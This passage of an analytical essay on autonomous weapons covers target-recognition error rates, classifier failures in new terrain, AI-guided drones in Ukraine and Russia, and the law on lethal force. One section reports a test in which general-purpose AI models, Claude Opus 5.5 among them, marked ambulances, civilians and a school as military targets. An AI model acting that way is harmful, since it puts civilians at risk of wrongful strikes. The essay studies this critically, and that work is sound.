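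### From sensor reading to strike

Automatic target recognition is software that finds and identifies targets. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) surveys its use with synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines echoes collected along an aircraft's path into a picture of the ground and works at night and through cloud. The survey divides the task into detection, which locates possible targets in a large image, and classification, which identifies the type of each one.

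The classifier is usually a neural network. Engineers train it on thousands of images that people have given labels such as "tank" or "bus", adjusting it until its outputs match the labels. It then produces a score for each label when given a new image. The designer chooses a confidence threshold, and the weapon treats an object as a target only if the score for a target label is above it. The score measures how well the image fits what the network has learned, so a score of 0.95 does not mean that the object has a 95 per cent chance of being military. A network can also give a high score to something unlike anything in its training.

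Many designs also combine several sensors, which engineers call fusion. This helps less when the sensors make related mistakes, as they usually do. Suppose that a camera and a radar each wrongly flag 1 per cent of civilian trucks, and that the weapon fires only when both flag a target. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would wrongly flag only one civilian truck in 10,000. The weapon would also miss more military trucks, since two sensors that each detect 95 per cent of them would agree on only about 90 per cent. But a civilian truck of the same model as the army's has the same shape and engine heat and much the same radar echo, so the second sensor is likely to repeat the first one's mistake.

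### Missed targets and wrongful strikes

Raising the threshold for classifying an object as a target, like narrowing a target profile, spares more civilian objects but misses more military ones. No setting eliminates both kinds of error unless the sensor and software can distinguish military from civilian objects perfectly.

The harm from a given error rate depends on the mix of military and civilian traffic. For example, if 1,000 trucks use a road and 20 of them are military, a weapon that detects 95 per cent of the military trucks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the civilian ones would strike 19 military trucks and about 10 of the 980 civilian ones. About a third of its strikes would hit civilian trucks, even though it classifies 99 per cent of civilian trucks correctly.

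The table shows what happens when the designer or the commander changes something. All the figures are illustrative.

| Case | Military trucks struck | Civilian trucks struck | Share of strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 1,000 trucks are military, 1% false alarms | 19 | about 10 | about a third |
| Same road, better sensor with 0.1% false alarms | 19 | about 1 | about 5% |
| Same road, original sensor with a stricter threshold | 14 | about 1 | about 7% |
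| 180 of 200 trucks are military, 1% false alarms | 171 | 0.2 on average | about 0.1% |

In the third row, the stricter threshold is assumed to cut false alarms to 0.1 per cent as well, but to lower detection from 95 to 70 per cent. An army willing to let six military trucks through instead of one could get most of the benefit of the better sensor without buying anything.

The general formula is short. Let *b* be the share of trucks that are military, *h* the share of military trucks that the weapon detects, and *f* the share of civilian trucks that it wrongly flags. The share of wrongful strikes is then

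*f* × (1 − *b*) ÷ [*f* × (1 − *b*) + *h* × *b*]

The first and last rows of the table describe the same weapon with the same threshold, but its strikes hit the wrong target nearly 300 times as often in the first. Whether an attack with it is lawful therefore depends on the setting as well as the sensor. A commander who knew that a third of the strikes would hit civilian trucks could hardly claim to have directed the attack at military objectives. The same weapon might easily satisfy distinction against a supply column behind the front, though the commander would still have to consider proportionality, including the risk to civilians beside the road.

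Limiting the number of attacks does not make up for a bad setting. On the first road, a weapon limited to two strikes would still be more likely than not to hit at least one civilian truck. The weapon's maker also cannot supply *b*. Like the number of lookalikes in the desert example, it has to come from the commander's knowledge of the place.

### When the ground or the angle changes

Test scores for *h* and *f* hold only for conditions like those of the test. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested a modern image-recognition network on MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles that researchers have used since the late 1990s. Such networks score about 99 per cent on the full images. When Shaya blanked out the vehicle and left only a thin frame of ground, the network still identified the right vehicle 73 per cent of the time, compared with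 10 per cent for guessing, because it had learned which patch of ground went with which vehicle.

A newer and much larger set, ATRNet-STAR, contains radar images of 40 types of civilian car, bus, van and truck in five kinds of terrain. Shaya trained the network on images of vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, then tested it on factory, urban and woodland scenes. Random guessing would identify 2.5 per cent of the vehicles correctly.

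| What the network was shown | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

In the new scenes the network did better without the background, which had become misleading. Training on more radar data did not solve the problem either. Shaya repeated the test with SARATR-X, a network first trained on about 180,000 radar images. It relied on the background even more than the ordinary network did, and scored 16.8 per cent in the new scenes.

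Accuracy also depends on the angle of the radar above the target. Networks scored between 83 and 89 per cent at the single angle on which Shaya had trained them. Average accuracy fell to 57 per cent at 15 degrees from that angle and to 26 per cent at 45 degrees. Training on several angles did not help when the total number of images stayed the same. Steep views were the hardest, which is a problem for a munition that ends its flight in a dive.

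One of Shaya's results is particularly relevant to civilians. When most vehicle types had training images from the test angle and a few did not, the network recognised those few only 9 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent when no type had such images. It misclassified most of them as types that did have images from that angle. An army is likely to have many pictures of enemy vehicles and far fewer of the vans and tractors in a particular district. A weapon trained on that collection could similarly mistake civilian vehicles for military ones.

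These percentages come from a test of naming 40 civilian models, some of them very similar, and should not be read as rates of wrongful strikes. A weapon does not need to identify the exact model, and telling a tank from a bus is easier. Armies may also have larger collections of images. But the drop from 96.8 to 22.8 per cent matters for any recognition test, because the low score could not have been predicted from the high one. It also suggests some caution about the more favourable half of Winter's verdict, since a machine that recognises objects superbly in one place may not do so in another.

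A weapon that holds fire whenever an image looks unfamiliar may refuse many targets it could identify correctly. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) measured the accuracy of fifty radar classifiers and, for four of them, compared it with how far each image lay from the training images. One test set contained 1,345 images taken from a slightly wider range of angles than the training set. The fifty classifiers on average identified this set very well, yet 66 to 75 per cent of its images counted as unfamiliar for one classifier, and 87 to 94 per cent for another. A weapon that held fire on every unfamiliar image would therefore have refused most of these targets. That would be safe for civilians, but the weapon would rarely work, and an army would be strongly tempted to loosen the safeguard.

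### Weather, disguise and jamming

Bad weather affects cameras much more than radar, and training images of military vehicles in fog or snow are scarce. One remedy is to generate them. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) used software to create images from written descriptions of vehicles in desert sand, muddy fields and city streets, in rain, dust storms and haze, and as seen through thermal cameras and in blurred surveillance footage. Training on these images improved detection when there were few real ones. But generated fog can only resemble the fog the image generator learned from, so a test in real fog is still necessary.

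Public figures on performance against camouflage, decoys and jamming are much harder to find. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* lists stability under electronic jamming and deliberately deceptive inputs as one goal of a recognition system, along with the ability to handle new targets and new imaging conditions. These are only goals, and a buyer would want test results showing how much error rates change when someone is trying to cause errors.

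Legally, it matters whether a recognition error harms civilians. A weapon that fails to recognise a tank under a camouflage net harms no civilians, and one that strikes a plywood tank in an empty field only wastes a warhead. Disguising military trucks as civilian ones is more dangerous, even if the weapon at first only fails to recognise them. An army that keeps missing its targets has a reason to lower the level of confidence the weapon needs before it attacks, and some of the additional strikes will then hit real civilian trucks.

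Jamming can spoil a radar image. On a drone with a camera, it leaves the camera working but cuts the radio link to the operator, and it may also disrupt satellite navigation. A drone that has lost its position may search outside the area its commander assessed, where the proportion of military vehicles could be quite different. *Without GPS and constant communication*, a report on AI in drones by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, cites an expert who warned that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could turn a drone into a threat to civilians or friendly troops. The expert expected operators to remain necessary in the short and medium term.

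### Locking on and choosing a target in Ukraine

Both sides in the war in Ukraine have put recognition software on their drones, mainly because of jamming. Much of this software only guides the drone to a target that a person has already picked. According to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, which relays reporting by Business Insider, many Ukrainian drones have a function called target lock. The operator marks a target in the camera picture, and the software keeps steering towards it if the link fails. Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал* describes one such add-on module, the TFL-1, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law.

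Near the village of Borysivka, jamming brought down two ordinary drones sent against a Russian drone team in some abandoned warehouses. A pilot named Lipa then flew a Bumblebee, a quadcopter with guidance software, to the site. The navigator confirmed the building by comparing the camera picture with a digital map, and Lipa flipped a switch. The drone lost contact on the way down but hit the outer wall. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu*, which describes the attack, cites the maker's documents for a figure of more than 1,000 combat flights by the spring of 2025.

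A thousand such flights are good evidence that software can follow a chosen object under jamming, but little evidence that it can choose one. To follow a warehouse, the software matches each video frame with one taken a fraction of a second earlier. It can do this without identifying the object as a warehouse, let alone determining who is inside. People had made those judgements before the switch, so the Bumblebee, used in this way, was not an autonomous weapon.

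The division is less clear for the Hornet, a Ukrainian drone with a longer range. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons from the fighting for a Ukrainian regiment, described it to Business Insider as a target-lock system whose operator stays in touch by satellite. He said that all systems now on the battlefield keep a person involved to a considerable extent. But Nick Brown of the defence publisher Janes told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of these drones towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto Russian targets as they find them (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). The two descriptions may both be accurate, for different missions. Brown added that the software had learned from thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment, which should help it recognise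 that equipment but not necessarily the civilian traffic around it.

Ukraine's raid on Russian air bases in June 2025 also falls between the two. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. By its account, some drones lost their signal, continued along a planned route with the help of AI, and armed their warheads automatically when they detected their targets. The setting was favourable because large aircraft parked on a bomber base are almost certainly military, so it is closer to the last row of the table of trucks than to the first.

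There are also reports of weapons that chose their own targets. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system on fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, which summarises the newspaper's investigation, adds that Russia had spent months testing self-targeting on another drone, the V2U. None of these accounts gives the number of attempts or wrongful strikes, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them.

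### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case is a Russian strike on 6 July 2026, described in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, which also draws on a New York Times investigation. Russian operators sent a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, towards a particular filling station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. On the final stretch, the onboard software, apparently trained to recognise propane tanks, selected the target. The drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii.

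The evidence that the drone chose its own aim point is fairly strong, although it comes mostly from one side in the war. Ukrainian air-defence officials detected no radio traffic from the group of about six drones. The computing modules were unencrypted, so investigators could read the stored terrain images and the code listing the types of object to attack. Nvidia, the American chipmaker, confirmed from photographs that the modules were its Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation, said these were the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with autonomous targeting.

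*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) somewhat overstates the drone's autonomy, because people had chosen the filling station and left the software to choose only the object within it. More importantly, the deaths were not clearly caused by a failure of recognition. The software may have correctly identified a propane tank before the drone hit the building, in which case a recognition score would have counted this as a success.

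Even perfect recognition would not have settled whether the attack was lawful. A propane tank at a filling station is not a military objective by nature. It could become one if the army drew its fuel there, but software trained to find tanks cannot detect whether the army does so. In Winter's terms, the drone observed and perhaps recognised the tank, and any judgement came from whoever had listed propane tanks as targets.

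Besides some 240 miles of netting against drones, Zaporizhzhia now has plastic sheets propped at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the drones' image recognition. If the sheets work, any accuracy the Russian developers measured before July is out of date.

### What AI developers say about their own models

The programs on these drones are small and specialised. The large general-purpose models that power chatbots can interpret a scene much more broadly, and in early 2026 the American defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted contracts that would allow it "any lawful use" of them. Anthropic refused to permit two uses, one of which was fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February, the company's chief executive wrote that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough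 to power fully autonomous weapons" and that such weapons cannot be relied on to exercise the critical judgement of trained troops (Amodei, 2026). Amodei did not object to these weapons in principle. He wrote that they may one day prove critical to national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to do joint research with the department on reliability, which the department had not accepted.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department the next day. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI rules out using its models to direct autonomous weapons, but does not say whether they would be reliable enough. To enforce this rule, it relies mainly on keeping its models in the cloud, since an autonomous weapon would need one on board. The contract is narrower than the company's rule, because it forbids using the models to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law,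 regulation or department policy requires human control. The department's directive does not require a person to approve each strike.

Newer evidence supports Amodei's assessment. In November 2026 the American evaluation firm Vals AI gave general-purpose AI models computer-generated drone views of battlefields and asked them to draw boxes around military targets. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 put boxes around ambulances, medical staff and, in one scene, 14 civilians. Several models marked surrendering soldiers.

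Vals AI also tested the models on real satellite images of Minab, in southern Iran, where a school adjoins a military compound. American missiles reportedly hit the school on 28 February 2026 and killed more than 150 people, most of them schoolchildren. When the researchers asked for military targets, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 included the school in 69 per cent of its responses, twice the rate of any other company's model. OpenAI's three models never marked it. Anthropic called the results "not acceptable".

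The test's scores depend on both how well a model recognises targets and how readily it marks anything. A model that refuses to take part will never mark a school, so a score of zero need not reflect better recognition. Vals AI also did not test a weapon with a specialised classifier and a threshold chosen for the purpose. The mistakes are still informative about context, because a broader understanding of the scene ought to help when a school is next to a barracks, and one of the most capable models available got that case wrong more often than not.

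### What a test cannot show

A weapon can make no mistakes in a test and still have a serious error rate. Suppose a weapon examines 1,000 civilian trucks and wrongly flags none. Its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, because a weapon with that rate would get through the test without a false alarm about one time in 20. On the road with 20 military trucks in 1,000, a rate of 0.3 per cent would make about 13 per cent of the strikes wrong. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, testers would have to run the weapon on about 3,000 civilian trucks without a single false alarm.

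The test would also need 3,000 different trucks. Shaya warns that radar images of the same vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical, so putting some in the training set and others in the test set will overstate the software's accuracy. Results from ten thousand pictures of 40 trucks are better evidence of how well the software recognises those trucks than of how well it would recognise traffic in another country.

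A larger test would not solve the remaining problems. Testers can measure *h* and *f*, but *b* depends on where and when the weapon is used, which they do not know. They can try only the decoys they have thought of, and the enemy can invent others after seeing the weapon in action. They can also score the weapon's answers only against labels such as "army truck", which do not establish whether attacking that truck would be lawful. These problems are consistent with Wood's objection in *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* to treating reliability as a simple measure.

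### Why no treaty sets an acceptable error rate

No treaty on the conduct of war sets a tolerable proportion of civilians among the people a weapon kills. States did agree to failure rates in the 1996 protocol on landmines, but these limit how long a mine remains dangerous. No more than 10 per cent of certain mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as mines after 120 days.

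Wood stresses in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that distinction is a rule about people's conduct. A commander who sends a weapon against a market breaks the rule even if the weapon is perfectly accurate. If a weapon hits a civilian truck despite every feasible precaution, the commander may not have broken it.

A single permitted error rate would also be too strict in some places and too lax in others. At the 1 per cent rate in the example, about one strike in 850 against the column would be wrongful, compared with one in three on the civilian road. The other rules also vary with circumstances. What counts as a feasible precaution changes when an army acquires a better sensor, and how much incidental harm is excessive depends on what a particular strike would achieve. Commanders might also come to treat a permitted error rate as the share of mistakes they are entitled to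 make.

An army that buys recognition software has to write an accuracy figure into the contract, and its lawyers need one for the weapon's legal review. The figure is useful to a commander only if it comes with a description of the test's terrain, viewing angles and mix of vehicles.

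## Whether a machine can tell when force is strictly necessary

In combat, a soldier who has correctly identified an enemy rifleman has usually established most of what the law requires before firing. For a police officer, correctly identifying an armed man is only a small part of what the law requires, because the officer also needs good reason to think that the man is about to kill or seriously injure someone and that nothing short of shooting him would prevent it.

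### The legal tests

The most detailed wording is in the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms*, which a UN crime congress adopted in Havana in 1990. Under Principle 9, officials may use firearms against people only when less extreme means are insufficient. They must be acting in self-defence, defending others from an imminent threat of death or serious injury, preventing a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life, or arresting a person who presents such a danger or stopping that person's escape. Intentional lethal use is restricted further and may "only be made when strictly unavoidable in order to protect life".

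Under other principles, officials must first try non-violent means as far as possible, identify themselves, and give a clear warning with enough time for the person to heed it, unless a warning would endanger someone or be pointless. Governments should also supply shields, armoured vehicles and less dangerous weapons, so that officials need their guns less often.

The Basic Principles are not a treaty, but many lawyers regard the key rules in them as binding international law, according to *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life*, a briefing from the Geneva Academy, a Swiss research centre.

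Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights permits a death only if it results from force that is "no more than absolutely necessary" for one of three purposes: defending someone from unlawful violence, making a lawful arrest or preventing an escape, and lawfully quelling a riot or insurrection. The European Court of Human Rights says in its guide to its case law that this test is stricter than the necessity test used elsewhere in the convention, and that the force must be strictly proportionate to its purpose.

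The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* (2019) interprets the right to life in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It treats potentially lethal force in law enforcement as an extreme measure, lawful only when strictly necessary to protect life or prevent serious injury from an imminent threat. Police may not use it to stop an escaping convict who poses no such threat. The same limits apply to soldiers on law enforcement missions.

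The committee's passage on autonomous weapons, on which Shany and Shereshevsky rely, accepts that some weapon could conceivably prove compatible with the right to life. But under that passage, a state cannot field one just because nobody has proved it unlawful.

### Recognition, prediction and value

Anyone who applies these tests has to decide whether this person poses an imminent threat to life, and whether a warning, a delay, capture or lesser force would be enough. This can require recognising whether a man is holding a gun or a telephone. It can also require predicting whether he would drop the gun if somebody shouted at him, because no camera can record that in advance. Finally, it takes a value judgement to decide how much danger an officer should accept to give him another ten seconds.

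Machines sometimes make better predictions than people, but it is hard to check a prediction that a suspect will not surrender unless he is shot. Officers learn that shooting him was avoidable if they hold fire and he surrenders, but once they shoot him, nobody can find out what he would have done a minute later. Engineers therefore cannot use records of police shootings to identify the unavoidable ones, the way they can use photographs to identify tanks. They could study standoffs that ended peacefully or stage new ones with actors, but actors do not fear for their lives as a suspect might. As a result, a police force could not check the machine's judgement with an ordinary accuracy test. This does not show that human officers judge better, because they learn from the same incomplete evidence.

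*Defending the Boundary* (Brehm, 2017), another Geneva Academy briefing, explains that officials must have objectively reasonable grounds to think that the person is about to kill or badly hurt someone. The law does not require certainty, so courts can excuse a mistake made for good reasons. A machine has no beliefs in the ordinary sense, so a court would probably look at the beliefs of whoever activated it, who may have known nothing about the person it shot. A defender could reply that relying on a well-tested machine is as reasonable as relying on a colleague who shouts that a man has a gun. That is a good reply for recognising the gun, but a weaker one for concluding that nothing less than shooting would work, because testers have little to check that conclusion against.

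### A car that does not stop

Suppose soldiers policing an occupied town protect a road barrier with an autonomous gun. At dusk a car approaches at 54 kilometres an hour. A flashing light and a loudspeaker order the driver to stop when the car is 150 metres away, ten seconds from the barrier, but it keeps coming.

At that speed, a driver braking hard on a dry road needs about 16 metres to stop. Until the car is that close, about one second from the barrier, a machine tracking only its movement cannot tell a distracted driver who will brake at the last moment from a bomber. By then the car is already close enough for a large bomb to kill the soldiers.

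The table shows how far a perfect sensor would help.

| Question | Kind of problem | What a perfect sensor would settle | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a threat to life? | Recognition and prediction | Whether the car contains weapons or explosives | Whether anyone intends to use them here |
| Is it imminent? | Prediction | Speed, distance and braking | Whether the driver will still stop |
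| Does it come from this person? | Mostly recognition | Who is driving and who is a passenger | Whether the driver knows what is in the boot |
| Would a warning or delay be enough? | Prediction and value judgement | Whether the driver looked at the light | Whether a second warning would work, and how much risk to accept while waiting |
| Could soldiers capture the driver? | Recognition and prediction | Whether a patrol is close enough | Whether the driver would give up |
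| Would lesser force be enough? | Prediction and value judgement | Whether a shot could hit the tyres | Whether the car would stop in time, and how much injury to passengers is acceptable |

Better sensors would prevent many wrongful shootings at this barrier. If the boot is empty and nobody is armed, the only remaining danger is that the car will run someone over. A bomb wired to a detonator would largely establish that force is necessary. Four gas cylinders are harder to interpret because they could be part of a bomb or a delivery to a restaurant.

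Suppose the machine estimates a 5 per cent chance that a car will attack, and that its estimates are accurate on average. If it fired on every car with that score, it would fire on 19 harmless cars for each attacker. At 20 per cent, it would fire on four harmless cars for each attacker. None of the legal texts sets an acceptable figure, so a person would have to choose one. If they chose it in an office, it would apply to drivers they had never seen.

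Whether shooting was necessary also depends heavily on what the soldiers did before the car arrived. Concrete blocks could have forced it to slow down, and a second barrier further up the road would have given them more time. The European Court takes the planning of an operation into account, so soldiers who install only a gun may be responsible for having no alternative to shooting. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a compilation of work by UN special rapporteurs, includes a 2010 report in which Philip Alston wrote that using piloted drones for targeted killing outside armed conflict is almost never likely to be legal. A person controls these drones but cannot use their missiles to arrest anyone.

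The army could also move its soldiers away from the barrier. If only equipment and no lives were in danger, the gun would have no lawful reason to fire at the driver. Brehm observes that a sentry weapon that removes the danger to human guards also removes a main justification for deadly force. This supports part of the argument from restraint, but the benefit comes from moving people out of danger, which an army can do without letting a machine decide when to shoot.

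### Targeting by category or by individual

In the real case of *Makaratzis v. Greece*, which began much like the example, a driver ignored a red light, and police shot and seriously injured him during a chaotic chase. The European Court criticised Greek law for giving officers no clear guidelines, and found that poor training and instructions had left them free to take "unconsidered initiatives". A supporter of autonomous weapons could fairly say that a machine would at least follow its instructions.

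But clear instructions can be unlawful too. Bulgarian rules once let police fire on any fugitive member of the armed forces who did not surrender immediately after a spoken warning and a warning shot. In *Nachova and Others v. Bulgaria*, the Court found those rules deficient because national law must make the use of firearms depend on a careful assessment of the situation, including the offence and the threat the person poses. A gun programmed to give two warnings and then shoot would follow almost the same rule as the Bulgarian police.

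Brehm explains such cases by contrasting IHL with human rights law. IHL allows soldiers to attack people because they belong to a category, such as enemy combatants. Human rights law requires officials to "individuate" force, meaning they must justify using it against this person, in these circumstances, at this moment. Even a violent criminal keeps the right to life, so correctly identifying someone as one is not enough to justify force.

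Several border cases support this reading. East Germany lined its western border with mines, including trip-wire fragmentation mines on the fence. Its former border commander argued that fences and signs had warned everyone, but the European Court condemned both the mines, for their automatic and indiscriminate effect, and the guards' categorical orders to stop people crossing at all costs. In a Turkish case, a boy, Erkan Erol, followed his sheep into a minefield around a military station and lost a leg. The Court accepted that the mines were there to protect the station, but found the fence and warning signs clearly insufficient to keep civilians out.

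The closest comparison with a modern sentry gun is a case from the buffer zone in Cyprus. According to Brehm, the Court held that the authorities still had to assess whether lethal force was absolutely necessary, even if an intruder ignored a warning, was suspected of carrying a weapon or wore an enemy uniform. A sentry gun's target profile could easily include all three of these criteria.

Brehm concludes that people must be personally engaged in every use of force outside the conduct of hostilities, even during a war. A gun that shot every prisoner of war who crossed the camp boundary would be unlawful. An authoritative commentary on the Third Geneva Convention says guards may not open fire automatically when a prisoner crosses such a boundary.

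The border cases, however, concern tripwires, pressure plates and human guards, not a machine that examines each person before it fires. Brehm answers that designers fix such a machine's responses beforehand, so the person it shoots is only an instance of a case they predicted. This is convincing for a fixed rule, but less so for software that can interpret a general instruction in light of what it observes, and such software has improved greatly since 2017. The cases show that somebody must assess the individual. They give weaker support to the claim that only a human could ever do so, because the courts were not considering a machine that might be able to.

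Brehm leaves open one possible exception, based on an example from Christof Heyns, who first raised autonomous weapons at the UN Human Rights Council. A hostage-taker comes into view for a split second, too briefly for a police sniper to react, but a machine recognises his face and fires. The police have already judged that only killing this man will save the hostages, and the machine only determines when to fire. If he puts down his gun and begins to talk, that judgement no longer holds, so somebody has to be watching and able to stop the shot.

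Alex Leveringhaus and Gilles Giacca have suggested programming weapons to follow the stricter human rights standard throughout at checkpoints where policing may turn into combat. Brehm doubts that engineers can encode a whole body of law, and adds that human rights law is not more protective than IHL in every respect. The proposal would still rule out the worst mistake at the checkpoint, applying the rules of combat to a family driving home, but it requires a machine that can judge when force is strictly necessary.

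### Reading people and talking to them

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that a machine is unlikely to be able to tell when force is strictly necessary. By its account, the law requires force to be necessary, proportionate to the threat and, if lethal, a last resort. The report says machines might misread facial expressions and tone of voice, could not weigh a suspect's state of mind and demands as an officer does, and would be unlikely to calm a standoff. The Basic Principles recommend training officers in persuasion, negotiation and mediation for that purpose.

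Some of these forecasts about technology are already out of date. Software can now hold a long conversation and translate it as it goes, so a machine might talk to the driver at the checkpoint more successfully than a foreign soldier who shares no language with him. Human Rights Watch also argues that a system without emotions could not predict other people's emotions. That does not follow, because people's behaviour gives evidence of what they feel, and software can learn from it. Officers also misread people, especially when frightened. Experiments would be needed to show whether a machine could persuade an armed man to surrender as often as a trained negotiator does, and the report cites none that compare the two.

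The report also points out that someone who faces an armed robot may not know what he is expected to do or how to show that he is harmless, however well the machine reads people. His fear may then look like aggression. The machine would be interpreting behaviour that it had caused, and videos of people confronting human officers would be poor training data for this. Better data could reduce the problem, but collecting it would mean pointing armed robots, or convincing imitations, at people who believed they were in danger.

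Demonstrations combine many of these difficulties. Protesters may push and shove without being violent, wear gas masks or carry mock weapons, and a peaceful march may contain a few people who throw stones. Human Rights Watch reports that the Human Rights Committee was stricter about assemblies than in its comment on the right to life. In 2020 the Committee said that fully autonomous weapons capable of lethal force against participants must never be used for law enforcement during an assembly, and it made no exception for weapons that prove accurate.

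Heyns's objection also went beyond accuracy. In 2013 he said the overriding question was whether machines should decide to kill at all, because if they should not, their technical competence is irrelevant. Heyns (2017) concluded that the rights to life and dignity rule out full autonomy in releasing force, even where other human rights considerations might seem to favour it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Human Rights Law*, a chapter of a Leiden University thesis, takes a more limited view. It accepts that autonomous weapons could comply with the rules on hostilities, but argues that people should keep making decisions that involve complex and often conflicting values. The checkpoint decision would qualify, since the soldiers' safety conflicts with that of a driver who may be harmless.

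### Whether a machine has any need to kill

Supporters of autonomous weapons say that a machine can take risks no soldier should have to take. Wood turns this into an objection in *The Problem with Killer Robots*, an earlier and more critical article than *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*. If a machine aims better than any soldier, processes information faster and can approach the enemy without endangering anyone on its own side, it could shoot enemy soldiers in the leg or take away their rifles. An army only needs its opponents to be unable to fight, so killing them is unnecessary if the machine can achieve this without doing so.

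The legal basis is Article 35(2) of Additional Protocol I, which bans weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". Wood also relies on the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding bullets on the ground that disabling enemy soldiers is sufficient. The argument depends on treating the software that chooses where to aim as part of the weapon. An ordinary rifle would then be lawful in a soldier's hands but unlawful on a robot programmed to aim at the chest. Wood accepts this difference because the treaties restrict the design of weapons and do not oblige soldiers to aim at arms and legs. This reading is still unusual, since the robot's bullet causes the same wound as the soldier's.

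The argument also depends on disabling people being about as effective as killing them. A man with a shattered knee can still fire a rifle or report a position by radio, and he may bleed to death. Wood concedes that if lethal weapons proved more effective, necessity alone would not forbid them. But Wood argues that the state would have to show in its legal review both that lethality brings a real advantage and that the machine must be able to kill without a person's approval.

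For the remaining cases, including aircraft whose missiles cannot wound selectively, Wood proposes asking a person. The machine could use non-lethal force on its own and request permission for force it predicted would kill. Wood would also allow a supervisor to give blanket permission at the start of an engagement, so that the weapon did not lose time. This weakens the safeguard considerably, because the supervisor would be approving the deaths of people not yet in view, without knowing whether any of them could be disarmed.

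Wood applies the argument only to lethal weapons, and welcomes machines that would disarm soldiers and let them go. That limit seems right in war, because an objection to needless killing does not apply to a robot that saws a rifle in half. In policing, however, even non-lethal force must be necessary. The UN Human Rights Committee allows Tasers, rubber bullets and similar weapons only where less harmful measures have failed or clearly would fail. A bullet aimed at the knee still counts as a use of firearms under Principle 9. Replacing the checkpoint's gun with a Taser would make mistakes less deadly, but someone would still have to judge whether a further warning would be enough. Heyns likewise held that the same issues of principle arise whether the force is lethal or not.

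### Whether soldiers must capture when they safely can

If Wood is right, a robot must spare enemies whom a human soldier may kill. Some lawyers think human soldiers must sometimes spare them too. The ICRC took this view in its 2009 guidance, although it did not expect soldiers to risk their lives to take prisoners. If an enemy officer is eating alone in a café, in a town the opposing army firmly controls, the ICRC's view implies that a nearby patrol should arrest him if it can do so safely. Its critics reply that the patrol may shoot him because he is a combatant, unless he surrenders or is otherwise out of the fight.

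Brehm reports that experts at a 2012 ICRC meeting disagreed on the closely related question of when the rules on hostilities govern a killing in armed conflict and when the policing standard does. Many held that the main or only test is the person's status, function or conduct. Most did not regard control over the area as decisive. The legal scholars Gloria Gaggioli and Robert Kolb give more weight to control over the individual, and consider whether an arrest is feasible in practice, even on territory the army does not hold.

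The strongest argument against a general duty to capture is that no treaty clearly states one. Critics also argue that soldiers in a fight cannot stop to consider an arrest. This is persuasive for a frightened infantryman but much less so for an autonomous weapon, because its supporters count the ability to wait among its advantages.

If the critics are right, an autonomous weapon used in combat does not have to assess whether capture is possible. Its use must still comply with distinction and the other rules on attacks, including the protection of people who are hors de combat. The UN Human Rights Committee mostly supports this conclusion, because it considers lethal force that complies with international humanitarian law generally not arbitrary. But it also says that states should generally disclose whether they considered less harmful alternatives.

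If the ICRC is right, the commander has to consider capture before activating the weapon. A loitering munition cannot take a prisoner, so the commander should not send it after the officer in the café if the patrol could safely arrest him. The commander could still use it against soldiers in a defended trench that nobody could reach without heavy losses, but would have to limit the attack to a period in which the situation was unlikely to change, because the defenders might be cut off and ready to surrender by the next morning.

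Brehm also concludes that a state with enough control over a situation to use graduated force, whether through an autonomous weapon or by other means, may no longer operate the weapon under the rules on hostilities. On that view, an army that gave its sentry guns better cameras, loudspeakers and a patrol on call might have to hold fire on enemy soldiers it could lawfully have shot with cruder guns.

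## When the law requires a human judgement, and about what

Lawyers who think the law requires human judgement in combat rely heavily on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which covers precautions in attack. Others find no such requirement in the article.

### The wording of Article 57

The main duties, such as doing "everything feasible" to verify targets, fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". An attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" once it becomes apparent that it is unlawful, but this clause does not specify who must notice this or who must act.

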